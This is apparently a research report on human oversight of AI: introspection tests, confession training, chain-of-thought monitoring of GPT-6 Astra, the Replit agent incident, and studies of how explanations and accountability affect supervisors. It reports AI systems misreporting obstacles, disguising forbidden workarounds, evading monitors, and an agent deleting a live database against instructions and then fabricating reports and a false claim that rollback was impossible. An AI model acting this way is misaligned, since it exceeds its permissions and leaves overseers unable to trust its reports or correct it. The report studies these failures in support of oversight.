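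Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tested this by changing a language model's activations, the numbers it produces internally as it processes text. Lindsey recorded the activations associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added them to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. Lindsey had told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" in this way, and asked it whether it noticed one and what it was about.

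Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials, under the settings that worked best. When Lindsey injected nothing, it and the other Claude models in public use never reported an injection in 100 trials. The injections did not make Claude Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree does not explain the result. In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean", and the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm.

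If a model detects tampering only 20% of the time, its denial is weak evidence that no tampering occurred. When a researcher tampers with the model in half of all trials, a denial lowers the probability of tampering only from 50% to about 44%. A report of tampering is better evidence, but 100 trials without a false alarm are still compatible with an underlying false-alarm rate of about 3%. If tampering occurred in one case out of a thousand, more than 99% of alarms would be false at that rate.

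The detection rate also depended on a well-prepared question. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested the model had recognised the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a later study, tells the model in advance that half the trials are controls, and grades whether it detects an injection separately from whether it names the right concept. Separate grading matters because a model might correctly signal that something is wrong and then invent what it is. Lindsey suspects this happened when the injected activations were random. Even in successful trials, details such as how intense the thought felt may be made up.

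In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation, where it made no sense, and asked whether the model had meant it. The model said the word was an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before that point, the model said the word was intentional. Its report depended on its internal state, as a grounded report should, but was still wrong about who had written the word, which is a problem for anyone trying to establish what a model intended.

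### Confessions

In December 2025, OpenAI published work on "confessions", in which it trained models to produce an honest report on their own conduct, separate from the answer. Separating the two is sensible because an answer has to be useful and well written as well as true, while the report only has to be honest.

A supervisor who receives confessions needs to know how often models hide misconduct and how often they confess to things they do not do. *Did you lie?* (2026) measured how often three models from other developers confess falsely, using 40 questions for each of four traits that nobody had trained the models to have. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct confessed to inventing citations in 8 of 40 answers, and to the other three traits, such as promoting itself, about as often. The other two, both Qwen models, confessed in at most 1 of 40 answers for any trait.

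A confession to inventing citations may be partly true, since language models often invent them without special training. The figures also don't measure OpenAI's method. But they are a reason not to trust an admission just because it is unflattering. A developer who believes a false confession may waste time trying to remove a fault the model doesn't have, and may damage something else in the process.

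### GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra's monitorability was lower than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is the degree to which an observer can work out something specific about a model's conduct, such as whether it will cause harm. It differs from faithfulness because a chain of thought can omit much of what produced an answer and still contain the fact a supervisor needs.

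OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which Astra performed a task and a second model, the monitor, then answered a question about what Astra had done. In some tests, the monitor had to decide whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer. OpenAI compared monitors that saw only the chain of thought, only the actions and final outputs, or everything. The score rewarded monitors both for catching real cases and for clearing the others, so a monitor gained nothing by flagging every case.

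The monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths of reasoning. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to Astra's shorter chains of thought, which often left out the evidence and were sometimes empty. Much of the gap closed when both models wrote at length, but it remained in one set of health questions. There, a change in the question shifted Astra's answers overall, but its chain of thought contained a rationale that looked independent of the change. The students who said that their mothers used Tide had similarly given a reason that left out what had influenced their answers.

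In some coding tasks, Sol tended to describe a forbidden workaround as bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described it as ordinary reorganisation of the code. OpenAI doesn't regard Astra's wording as necessarily deliberate concealment. Whether or not it is deliberate, the wording makes a supervisor who skims the reasoning more likely to miss the workaround.

The monitor with access only to actions and outputs did better with Astra than with Sol. Part of this improvement is real, because Astra's final answers to the health questions cited the change more often. OpenAI attributes other parts to the monitor's errors. The monitor with access to everything generally did worse with Astra.

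Astra can also complete many more tasks than earlier models without writing any reasoning, so a supervisor can examine only its actions. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded, though OpenAI found no evidence that it could hide the reasoning for a hard task inside unrelated text. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra breaks security and safety rules less often than Sol. A company might reasonably accept less insight into a model that behaves better, but it would then be relying on the behavioural tests, and OpenAI lists a model's awareness of being tested as one of their limits.

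Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good can make its reasoning less informative, and OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant direct pressure of this kind affected Astra. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra's use of "looped Transformers", which pass information through the same layers of the network several times, alarmed several safety experts. They were less worried about Astra itself than that other companies might take the technique further, until nobody could read their models' reasoning.

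In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study from November, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) examined how much models can do without a chain of thought and how well they can control what it contains. Models that were better at predicting text, and some with changed architectures, could do more without it. Training by reward and training on text from other models could both increase their control over its contents. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more capable.

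Systems also give false accounts in ordinary reports of their work. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra sometimes reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused, usually with no obvious sign of this in its chain of thought. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes a passage in which OpenAI says the later GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports. A supervisor will trust work she should check if she doesn't know about a real obstacle, and may give up on something that would have worked if she believes in an imaginary one.

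### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin nearly lost his data because of an obstacle that did not exist. Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit. *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (The Register, 2025) reports that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. According to SFist (2025), he said the agent deleted his live database anyway, then fabricated reports and user data.

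The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database, according to a post of his that LatestLY reproduces. He then discovered that the rollback worked. If he had accepted the agent's answer, he would have lost data he could have restored.

Sterz and colleagues say that an effective supervisor needs to know, among other things, which interventions exist, and Lemkin lacked this knowledge. The Stack pointed out that Replit's own guide described a rollback that covered database changes. But the guide referred to the "development environment", and Lemkin had lost a live database, so a careful reader might still have been unsure whether the rollback applied. The agent had just broken his instructions and was a poor source on what could be repaired, so the reliable way to find out was to ask someone at Replit or try the rollback.

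According to SFist, the agent also explained the deletion by saying it had "panicked". This sounds plausible because people do reckless things when they panic, and the human writing used to train models contains many such explanations. The published accounts don't show that anyone tested whether a state resembling panic had caused the deletion.

Replit didn't need to know why its agent had deleted the data before adding safeguards. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company automatically separated development databases from live ones. It also improved its rollback systems and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Like a deny list, the separation can protect live data whatever caused the agent to act.

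### Logs and self-reports as evidence

An independent log is a record of a system's actions that a separate program keeps and the system cannot edit. In Lemkin's case, such a log could have shown which command deleted the data, when it ran and which earlier copies survived. The log must be independent because an agent that fabricates reports could also fabricate entries in a log it keeps itself.

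Whether a log or a self-report is good enough depends on the correction.

| Correction | Independent log | Self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Overrule an output | Enough if it shows a clear breach of a rule or the use of wrong data | Enough only if the supervisor can check it |
| Stop the system | Enough if it shows harmful actions in time | An admission is often enough, but a reassurance is not |
| Undo an effect | Enough if it shows what changed and an earlier copy exists | Not enough, though it may show where to look |
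| Alter the system | Enough to block an action, but often not to remove its cause | Not enough, but it may suggest a cause to test |

A supervisor can treat admissions and reassurances differently because believing a false one has different consequences in each case. If an agent reports that it has just deleted a customer's files, she can pause it at once and look. If the report is false, she loses a few minutes. If the agent falsely reports that nothing is wrong and she lets it continue, she may lose the rest of the files. Where stopping a system is itself dangerous, as on an aircraft in flight, she needs better evidence than an admission before she stops it.

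OpenAI's tests indicate that a monitor can recognise many highly destructive actions without reading the chain of thought. But a model that does poor work on purpose may leave the same log of actions as one that tried and failed. A supervisor can reject the work without knowing which happened, but she probably needs to know before she alters the model. More practice might help a model that lacks skill, but it would not give a deliberately underperforming one a reason to try harder. The chain of thought can provide evidence of whether the failure was deliberate, and OpenAI's monitoring of Astra uses both the chain of thought and the actions.

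An unverified self-report can still be useful as a suggestion. If an agent blames its mistake on an ambiguous instruction, a developer can reword the instruction, run the task twenty times with each version on a copy of the data, and count the mistakes.

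## Whether explanations help people catch and overrule errors

If a supervisor would accept a program's loan refusal with or without an explanation, giving the supervisor a true one does not help the applicant. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, therefore value an explanation by how much it improves the decisions of the person who receives it.

### The value of an explanation

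Their method comes from decision theory. A supervisor chooses an action a, such as accepting an output or reversing it, without knowing the state s, such as whether the output is right. A utility function u(a, s) gives a score to each action in each state. Before choosing, she may receive a signal v, which can be any piece of information, including an explanation. The best average score she can expect with the signal is

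R(V) = E_v[ maxₐ E(u(a, s) | v) ]

For each signal she might receive, she works out how well each action would do on average and picks the best one. R(V) is the average of these best results over all the signals. Without a signal she has to treat every case alike, and the most she can expect is

R(∅) = maxₐ E(u(a, s))

The value of the information is R(V) − R(∅). For someone who reasons perfectly, it is never negative, because she can ignore the signal. It is zero if no signal would change her choice. A bank clerk who cannot reverse a refusal has only one action, so by this measure even the fullest explanation has no value to the clerk, although a court might later find it valuable.

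Suppose a program answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. A supervisor who knows only this rate should accept every answer, which gives 90 right decisions. Now suppose each answer comes with an explanation that she finds convincing 80% of the time, whether the answer is right or wrong. She is convinced by 72 of the 90 right answers and 8 of the 10 wrong ones. That means 72 of the 80 answers that convince her are right, as are 18 of the 20 that don't, which is 90% in both cases. She should still accept every answer, so the explanations don't help her decide. If she trusts her impression and reverses the 20 answers that don't convince her, she corrects 2 errors and makes 18 new ones, which leaves 74 right.

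A better explanation might expose half of the 10 errors in 100 answers, perhaps by citing documents that turn out not to exist, without making any right answer look wrong. The person checking the answers would then reverse 5 of them and end up with 95 right, 5 more than without the explanation.

False alarms reduce this value. If the explanation exposes the same 5 errors but also makes 15 right answers look wrong, reversing all 20 would leave her with 80 right, and she would do better to ignore the explanation. But even an explanation too unreliable to act on can help if she can check answers against the original records. She could check only those 20 and still reach 95, whereas without the explanation she would have to check about 50 answers at random to find 5 errors.

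### What an ideal reasoner already has

Guo and colleagues also prove a result that seems to make explanations pointless. Suppose someone computes an explanation Z only from a program's inputs X and its output Ŷ. Their Proposition 1 states that

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

An ideal reasoner who already has the inputs and the output gains nothing from the explanation. Anyone who has the inputs, the output and the rule for producing explanations can produce the explanation herself, and if she is given it, she can discard it and keep the rest. By a theorem of the statistician David Blackwell, two sets of information that can each be derived from the other support equally good decisions. The same argument applies to the output, because someone with all the inputs and perfect reasoning does not need the program's answer.

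Real supervisors cannot reason like this. If someone claims that 8,051 is not a prime number, most people cannot tell whether the claim is true. If he adds that it is 83 times 97, they can check with a pencil in a minute. The explanation states only what already follows from the number, but it makes the claim much easier to check.

Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of limited reasoner who might benefit from explanations. One takes in only part of the evidence, and may find it easier to draw a conclusion from a few highlighted words than from a long document. The other understands the evidence but chooses badly because she lacks time or attention. She can compare the highlighted words with her own view of what matters and estimate whether the program is right. Someone who knows nothing about the subject or the program can't make that comparison, and needs more direct information, such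 as the probability that the answer is right.

Proposition 1 also does not apply when the supervisor lacks some of the inputs. The log entry for an identity check helped the bank's supervisor because she could not see the check herself. For the same reason, a developer can learn from a record of what an agent did overnight, however well she reasons.

### Following good and bad advice alike

In one of the first large tests, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. Some participants could see how the model weighed each feature of an apartment, and others saw only its estimate. Seeing the workings of a simple model made people better at predicting its estimates. But people who saw a model's workings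 were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

Language models can now write a fluent case for almost any recommendation. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested how such rationales affect people's decisions. In the study, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions on whether to advance 48 real entries to a social impact challenge run by MIT Solve. One group worked without AI, another saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and a third saw the recommendation with a written rationale. Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, says in ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox* that the AI was not really explaining itself in these rationales. They gave reasons for passing or rejecting an entry, so they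 are justifications in the sense used here.

Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to decide as the model recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. The rationale mattered most when the model was wrong. Four experts had rated the proposals, and the model recommended rejecting some that they rated highly. According to Ayoubi, evaluators overrode these mistaken rejections about 80% of the time when the model gave no rationale and about 40% of the time when it did. He gave these figures in conversation, so they are probably rounded.

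Versions of the study differ on whether the group with rationales did better than the group without AI. The conference paper reports that both AI groups did. A later version, quoted in iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports an improvement only for the group given recommendations without rationales. In both versions, the rationales led people to follow the AI more without improving their decisions. Rationales may still suit some organisations, because they also led evaluators to advance fewer weak proposals, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* by the technology firm Okoone. Okoone puts agreement with the AI at about 75% in both AI groups. If that is right, an employer who monitored only the agreement rate would have missed the change in which errors evaluators caught.

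Average accuracy can rise even when people catch fewer of the AI's errors. DHInsights describes a study of diagnosis in which a language model's explanations raised participants' accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1% with an explanation and by 14.6% with the answer alone. If these are percentage points and the AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, people with explanations gain about 12 correct diagnoses and lose about 2. They are more accurate overall but catch fewer of the AI's errors than people who see only its answer, so average accuracy is the wrong measure for a hospital that employs a doctor to catch those errors.

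### Whether people read them

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analyses data from 283 people who each judged whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. For each student, participants made a choice, saw a program's suggestion, and then chose again. The program was right in 11 of the 15 cases. Most participants also saw an explanation of how much each fact about the student had counted towards the suggestion, shown as highlighting, a bar chart or text. The researchers had assumed that participants would read these explanations.

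To test attention in the later round of the study, one explanation included an instruction to pick the wrong answer, and 87% of the participants shown it missed the instruction. Spillner and colleagues concede that they had hidden it too well, in an easy case where the program agreed with everyone's first choice. But participants generally spent only about half as long on suggestions that agreed with them as on those that didn't. This is a sensible way to save time unless the supervisor and the program have made the same mistake. In that case, she has the least reason to read the explanation, even though it might be her only hint that something is wrong.

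When the program disagreed with participants, they switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. These rates varied a lot between groups.

| Explanation and participants | Switched when the program was right | Switched when the program was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Text, no experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Text, experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |
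| Bar chart, experience with AI | 53.0% | 59.0% |

The text was about equally persuasive to people without experience of AI whether the program was right or wrong, which made it almost as worthless as the explanation in the earlier example. Spillner and colleagues did not test these differences between groups statistically, so the bar chart may not be more persuasive when the program is wrong. The text and the bar chart showed the same kind of information, so the format alone can change how many people an explanation persuades.

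### The average over many experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. These yielded 370 measured effects, about half of which involved explanations. The explanations did not significantly improve decisions. According to the summary in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people working with an AI system did worse on average than the person or the system alone, whichever was better. The losses came in decision-making tasks, whereas people who created content with an AI tended to gain.

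The result also depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but usually did worse than the AI when the AI outperformed people. This is probably because someone who knows more than the system can tell which of its answers to overrule, while someone who knows less overrules many correct ones. This is a bad sign for oversight of systems that become more capable than their supervisors. The average effect of explanations is less informative, because explanations could help in some tasks and do harm in others.

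Radiologists have this difficulty even without explanations. In an interview published by MIT IDE, a researcher describes an AI that is more accurate than about three-quarters of radiologists. Radiologists who saw its assessments shifted their own towards them, but on average became no more accurate. They improved when the AI's assessment was confident, particularly when it was that a patient did not have the condition. Since their average accuracy stayed the same, they presumably did worse in some other cases.

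### Where explanations have helped

Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments to find out why explanations help in some tasks and not others. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, which they did poorly without help. Highlighting the words that most influenced the program's judgement raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing them similar reviews raised it by 8. In the other, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. They already did this well without help, and the explanations changed their accuracy by −2 to +1 percentage points. Guo and colleagues recommend first testing people without explanations to find out what they miss and whether an explanation could provide it.

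In another condition of the hotel experiment, the highlighted words were random, and accuracy still rose by 7 points. Random highlights contain no information about the program's reasons, so much of the gain from the real ones may have another cause. Perhaps any highlighting makes a program's answer look better supported, so people follow it more often, and if the program is accurate they will be right more often. Measuring accuracy alone cannot show whether people judged the answers better or just followed the program more.

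Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) found a clearer benefit in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In five studies, 731 participants looked for the way out of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. The researchers proposed that people weigh the effort of checking the advice against what they stand to gain. In line with this, overreliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money was at stake. Explanations reduced overreliance when checking them was much easier than solving the maze. An explanation of a medical diagnosis rarely makes checking so easy, and the researchers suggest that some earlier experiments found no benefit because their explanations did not make checking easy enough.

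Fok and Weld (2024) argue that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets a person verify the answer. Guo and colleagues disagree. A warning that a program does badly on a certain kind of case doesn't help a supervisor verify the answer, but it can lead her to rely on her own knowledge instead, which may lead to a better decision.

A reviewer's own knowledge can also make an explanation more valuable. In an experiment in Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), an AI labelled a loan "high risk", possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether this gap was the cause. According to the D^3 Institute at Harvard, they were then told, for free, that the borrower had spent those years studying for a professional certificate. Someone who knows about the certificate has a good reason to overrule the label if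 the gap caused it, but the certificate is much less relevant if something else did. Each piece of information is therefore more useful with the other, and Chan found that people undervalued explanations even when the explanations improved accuracy in this way.

Dhanorkar and colleagues cite an experiment by Shang and colleagues in which people made better decisions with an AI when they had counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have had to be different for the output to change. Guo and colleagues tested explanations on a supervisor that was itself a language model and had to judge whether another model had been trained on toxic comments. Descriptions of the five most important patterns in the other model's internal activity raised the supervisor's accuracy by 4 points. Three patterns contained nearly all the useful information but raised accuracy by only 2 points, so the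 supervisor left much of that information unused.

### Making people think before they agree

If people accept explanations too easily, a designer can try to make them think first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways to do this with 199 participants who chose healthier ingredients for meals. One design asked people to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only on request. According to Spillner and colleagues' summary, the designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but people liked them less. A supervisor with hundreds of cases to review may look for a way around a design she dislikes.

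Deciding first also has a drawback, because people who have worked hard on an answer may become attached to it and resist good advice as well as bad. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, each doubling of the time a participant spent on the first choice cut the odds of switching by 18%. Even so, a study of clinical diagnosis published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 suggests having users commit to a hypothesis before they see the AI's output, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*.

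Another approach is to show people the case for each side. Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four difficult questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They told participants that a language model was right most of the time, and its initial answer was right for three of the four questions. Everyone could question the model freely, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers.

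People who had read both arguments caught more of the model's errors than the other half did. Their overall accuracy was also higher, at 73% compared with 69%, but this difference was not statistically significant. Neither group was more accurate than the model itself, which scored 75%. The researchers had not planned the analysis that showed the benefit when the model was wrong, so that result needs confirmation. When participants did do better than the model, it was often by getting it to contradict itself. Recchia and colleagues warn that this would fail against a model that is wrong but consistent. Their participants also questioned GPT-3.5, which is now very old.

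Checking answers online did not solve the problem either. In a second study, 106 people answered 48 questions each and spent about 20 minutes per question checking the model's answer online. Half also received a list of things to look up, written by the same model. The group with the list scored 73%, compared with 74% for the group without it. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

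Teaching people that a system makes mistakes can lead them to rely on it too little. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) had 234 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with help from a program. The program was right 80% of the time and highlighted the words behind each judgement. After ten reviews, three of the four groups worked through eight practice cases in which half of the program's answers were wrong. They corrected the highlighting, said whether the answer was right and received feedback.

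On the next ten reviews, their accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. When they disagreed with the program, they switched to its answer 28% of the time, down from 34%. Tiredness may explain part of the drop, since the sessions averaged 51 minutes. But participants in the study as a whole already thought the program was right only about 58% of the time, and practice with so many wrong answers is unlikely to have corrected that. They would have scored 80% by accepting every answer. General suspicion makes a supervisor overrule more outputs without helping her choose which ones to overrule.

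### Supervisors who have to justify their decisions

An institution can require explanations from the supervisor as well as from the system. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested this in a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. The researchers counted errors of omission, in which people missed a problem because the aid did not report it, and errors of commission, in which people followed the aid although more reliable information contradicted it. People held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer of these errors.

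Holding supervisors accountable for their own performance matters especially for errors of omission, because explanations usually accompany an output. If an aid fails to sound an alarm, there is usually no explanation to examine, and the supervisor will find the problem only if she checks other sources of information. Having to account for her performance gives her a reason to check them.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found a similar pattern among professional pilots. Those who felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. However, careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so the study cannot establish that feeling accountable made them more careful.

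Having to justify a decision does not always improve it. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research and concluded that people think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. For this to happen, the audience must also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care more about accuracy and how the decision was reached than about a particular outcome. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to say it, and people who have already committed themselves tend to focus on defending what they did.

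Many workplaces would not meet these conditions. A loan officer who knows that her manager dislikes delays can satisfy him by approving whatever the program recommends. If the bank asks for her reasons only after a complaint, she will probably try to defend the decision rather than look for the error. If she must file a report only when she overrules the program, as in the case Sterz and colleagues imagined, she can avoid the report by agreeing with the program.

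A program's written rationale makes agreement easier still, because the reviewer can use it as her own justification. Okoone makes this point about the innovation experiment, where a rationale gave evaluators a ready-made case for rejecting a proposal. A bank could reduce the temptation to agree by asking her to justify a random sample of her decisions, including those where she agreed with the program, using evidence she found herself.

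Money is a different incentive from having to give reasons, and its effects are mixed. Higher stakes reduced overreliance in the maze studies. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, the prospect of a £6 bonus made no significant difference. That reward was very indirect, though, because it depended on whether the same model later did better on similar questions by imitating the participant's way of questioning it. In their second study, later participants earned $15 for each correct answer and did about as well as earlier participants who did not receive this payment. The instructions had also changed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of payment.

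Payment can even give people a reason to avoid explanations. In Chan's main experiment, participants acting as lenders became more likely to override an AI's most profitable recommendation when explanations revealed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers. But participants whose bonuses depended on repayment asked for the AI's predictions and avoided the explanations. This reluctance faded when the explanations appeared to be purely financial, which suggests that people did not want to know about the discrimination. When an institution makes explanations optional, the supervisors who most need them may not request them.

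In Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that as AI systems fail less often, motivating people to oversee them becomes more expensive. Suppose a firm pays a supervisor only for the errors she catches. If the system makes 10 errors in 100 outputs, she can earn ten bonuses by checking every output. If it makes only 1, the bonus has to be ten times as large to make the same work equally worthwhile.

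Long periods of watching may also make the supervisor worse at it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing AI agents degrades the abilities that oversight requires, and recommends measuring how well the oversight works. The firm can do this by inserting known errors among the real outputs and counting how many she catches. If the system makes 1 error in every 100 outputs and the firm adds 4 more, she has five chances to earn a bonus instead of one. The firm can also ask how she reached her decision in cases where it knows the right answer. The inserted errors have to resemble the system's own, or she will learn to recognise them and still miss the real ones.

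## Whether knowing the cause of an error shows how to repair it

A clerk who reverses a wrong loan refusal helps one applicant. To prevent the same error in later cases, the bank has to decide what to change in the program. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* gives this as one reason to require explanations. Outside AI, people who improve a decision process over time typically use explanations to make sure they make the right changes.

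Knowing the cause of a fault shows how to repair it when a car has a flat battery, because mechanics already know what charging a battery does. Nobody has comparable knowledge of most programs that learn from examples, so a developer may find out what produced an error and still not know which change would remove it. One alternative is to build the program so that the user can correct it by editing the explanation itself.

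### Editing the program's reasons

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues proposed in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015) that a program should show the reasons for each prediction and let the user correct it by changing those reasons. Their prototype, EluciDebug, sorts messages into a hockey folder and a baseball folder. It treats each word as a separate piece of evidence and multiplies the evidence.

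Suppose both folders hold the same number of messages. The word "Stanley", as in ice hockey's Stanley Cup, is four times as likely in a hockey message as in a baseball message. "Tuesday" is twice as likely in a baseball message, but only by chance, because the program has learned from very few messages. For a new message that contains both words, the odds are 4 × ½, or 2 to 1 in favour of hockey. If the user sees "Tuesday" among the reasons and removes it, the odds become 4 to 1, and the program will also ignore "Tuesday" in every later message.

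The edit works because the explanation is faithful. The program uses only the words and the folder sizes, so changing them changes the program. Editing a reason can also be more precise than correcting an output. In an example from Kulesza and colleagues, Alice gets messages about hockey and about work from the same colleague, Bob. If she only moves one of his hockey messages to the sports folder, the move doesn't indicate whether she did so because of the subject or the sender.

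Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people half an hour to improve a classifier that had learned from ten messages. Forty used EluciDebug, and the other 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only label messages. The EluciDebug group scored 0.85 and the other group 0.77 on a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed messages and false matches. Each action by the EluciDebug group also improved the classifier about twice as much as each action by the other group.

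In that comparison, the group that only labelled messages had classifiers limited to ten words. When the researchers let all the classifiers use every word in the labelled messages, that group scored higher, 0.94 against 0.87, because its members had labelled an average of 182 messages each and the EluciDebug users only 47. Correcting a classifier's reasons seems most valuable when examples are scarce. With enough correct examples, people can repair a program like this without knowing why it was wrong.

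### Explanations with and without feedback

The EluciDebug group had both explanations and the power to edit them, so the experiment cannot show how much either contributed. Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) varied the two separately in *No Explainability without Accountability*. (By "accountability" they mean a way for users to give feedback, which is much less than the term means in this report.) In each of two experiments, 180 people each reviewed 20 emails that a program had classified as being about hockey or baseball. Half the participants saw the three words that most influenced each prediction highlighted. A third could give no feedback, a third could confirm or correct the label, and a third could name three words that the program should use. The program was right about 76% of the time in the first experiment and 94% in the second.

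With the weaker program, explanations made people more frustrated and less trusting, while being able to give feedback made them less frustrated and more trusting. Explanations without feedback were therefore the worst combination, although this seems to be only the sum of the two effects. Participants' comments suggest that they were frustrated mainly because the explanations showed how bad the program was. With the better program, people were less frustrated overall, but asking them to name words without showing them an explanation lowered their trust.

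Smith-Renner and colleagues applied the participants' feedback only after the sessions. Naming words raised the weaker program's accuracy to 86.2% on average, and correcting labels raised it to 83.6%. Participants who had seen explanations of the program's bad reasons repaired it no better than those who hadn't, with a difference in accuracy of less than 0.2 percentage points.

This may be because anyone who knows the two sports can name useful words without help. The explanations were also of little use because participants could suggest good words but could not tell the program to ignore bad ones. EluciDebug users could, and on average they removed more than seven of the ten words the program had started with. Users have to see a bad reason before they can remove it, so an explanation is more useful for repair when they can act on what it reveals.

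Many participants also expected a program's errors to be fixed even though nobody had repaired it. Among those who could not give the weaker program feedback, 53% predicted that it would now correctly classify an email it had got wrong. Some wrote that it would learn from its mistakes. An employee who believes this may not report an error, because she assumes the program has already detected it.

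### Correcting a step in the middle

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes programs that reach their answers through concepts that specialists use. One of them grades arthritis in knee x-rays. It first estimates ten concepts, such as how much the joint space has narrowed and how large the bone spurs are, then uses only those estimates to calculate a grade from 0 to 3. A radiologist can change an estimate and have the program recalculate the grade.

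A simplified version with two concepts, each also scored from 0 to 3, might use the formula

grade = ½ × narrowing + ½ × spurs

If the program estimates narrowing at 1 and spurs at 3, the grade is 2. The radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and changes the spur estimate to 0, so the grade falls to 0.5. She has corrected the grade without working it out herself.

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the program's estimates with values that radiologists had already recorded. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the program's typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. They also tested a program that identifies 200 species of bird from attributes such as wing colour. That program improved greatly only after they corrected several groups of attributes, partly because they chose the groups at random.

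But a radiologist can correct a real mistake and make the grade worse. Suppose the first stage always estimates spurs at half their true size. If the second stage learned from those estimates, it may have learned to compensate by counting spurs twice as heavily:

grade = ½ × narrowing + 1 × spurs

If a patient's true scores are 1 for narrowing and 2 for spurs, the correct grade is 1.5. The program estimates spurs at 1 but still gets 1.5 because its two errors cancel. When the radiologist corrects the spurs score to 2, the grade rises to 2.5.

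Something similar may have happened in one version that Koh and colleagues tested. They had trained it mainly to get the final grade right, so its concepts matched the radiologists' less well, and correcting them slightly increased its error. Another version, whose second stage had learned from the radiologists' own values, did best when all ten concepts were corrected but slightly worse than the others when none were. A hospital therefore has to estimate how often radiologists will step in before choosing how to train the program.

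Each correction also changes only one patient's grade. If the same flaw appears in tomorrow's images, the radiologist has to make the correction again. To change the program itself, the hospital would have to save her corrections and train the first stage on them. The concepts would help because they show which stage made the mistake.

### Training a program not to use a reason

In explanatory interactive learning, the user marks a reason as wrong, and further training penalises the program for relying on it. Andrew Ross, Michael Hughes and Finale Doshi-Velez published an influential version in 2017. In simplified form, training minimises

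prediction error + λ × Σ (∂output/∂input)²

where the sum covers the inputs that the user has marked. The derivative measures how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If a bank's program calculates a score as 0.6 × income + 0.4 × postcode rating, and the user marks the postcode, the penalty is λ × 0.4². Training then shrinks the 0.4 until any further reduction would cost more in accuracy than it saved in penalty.

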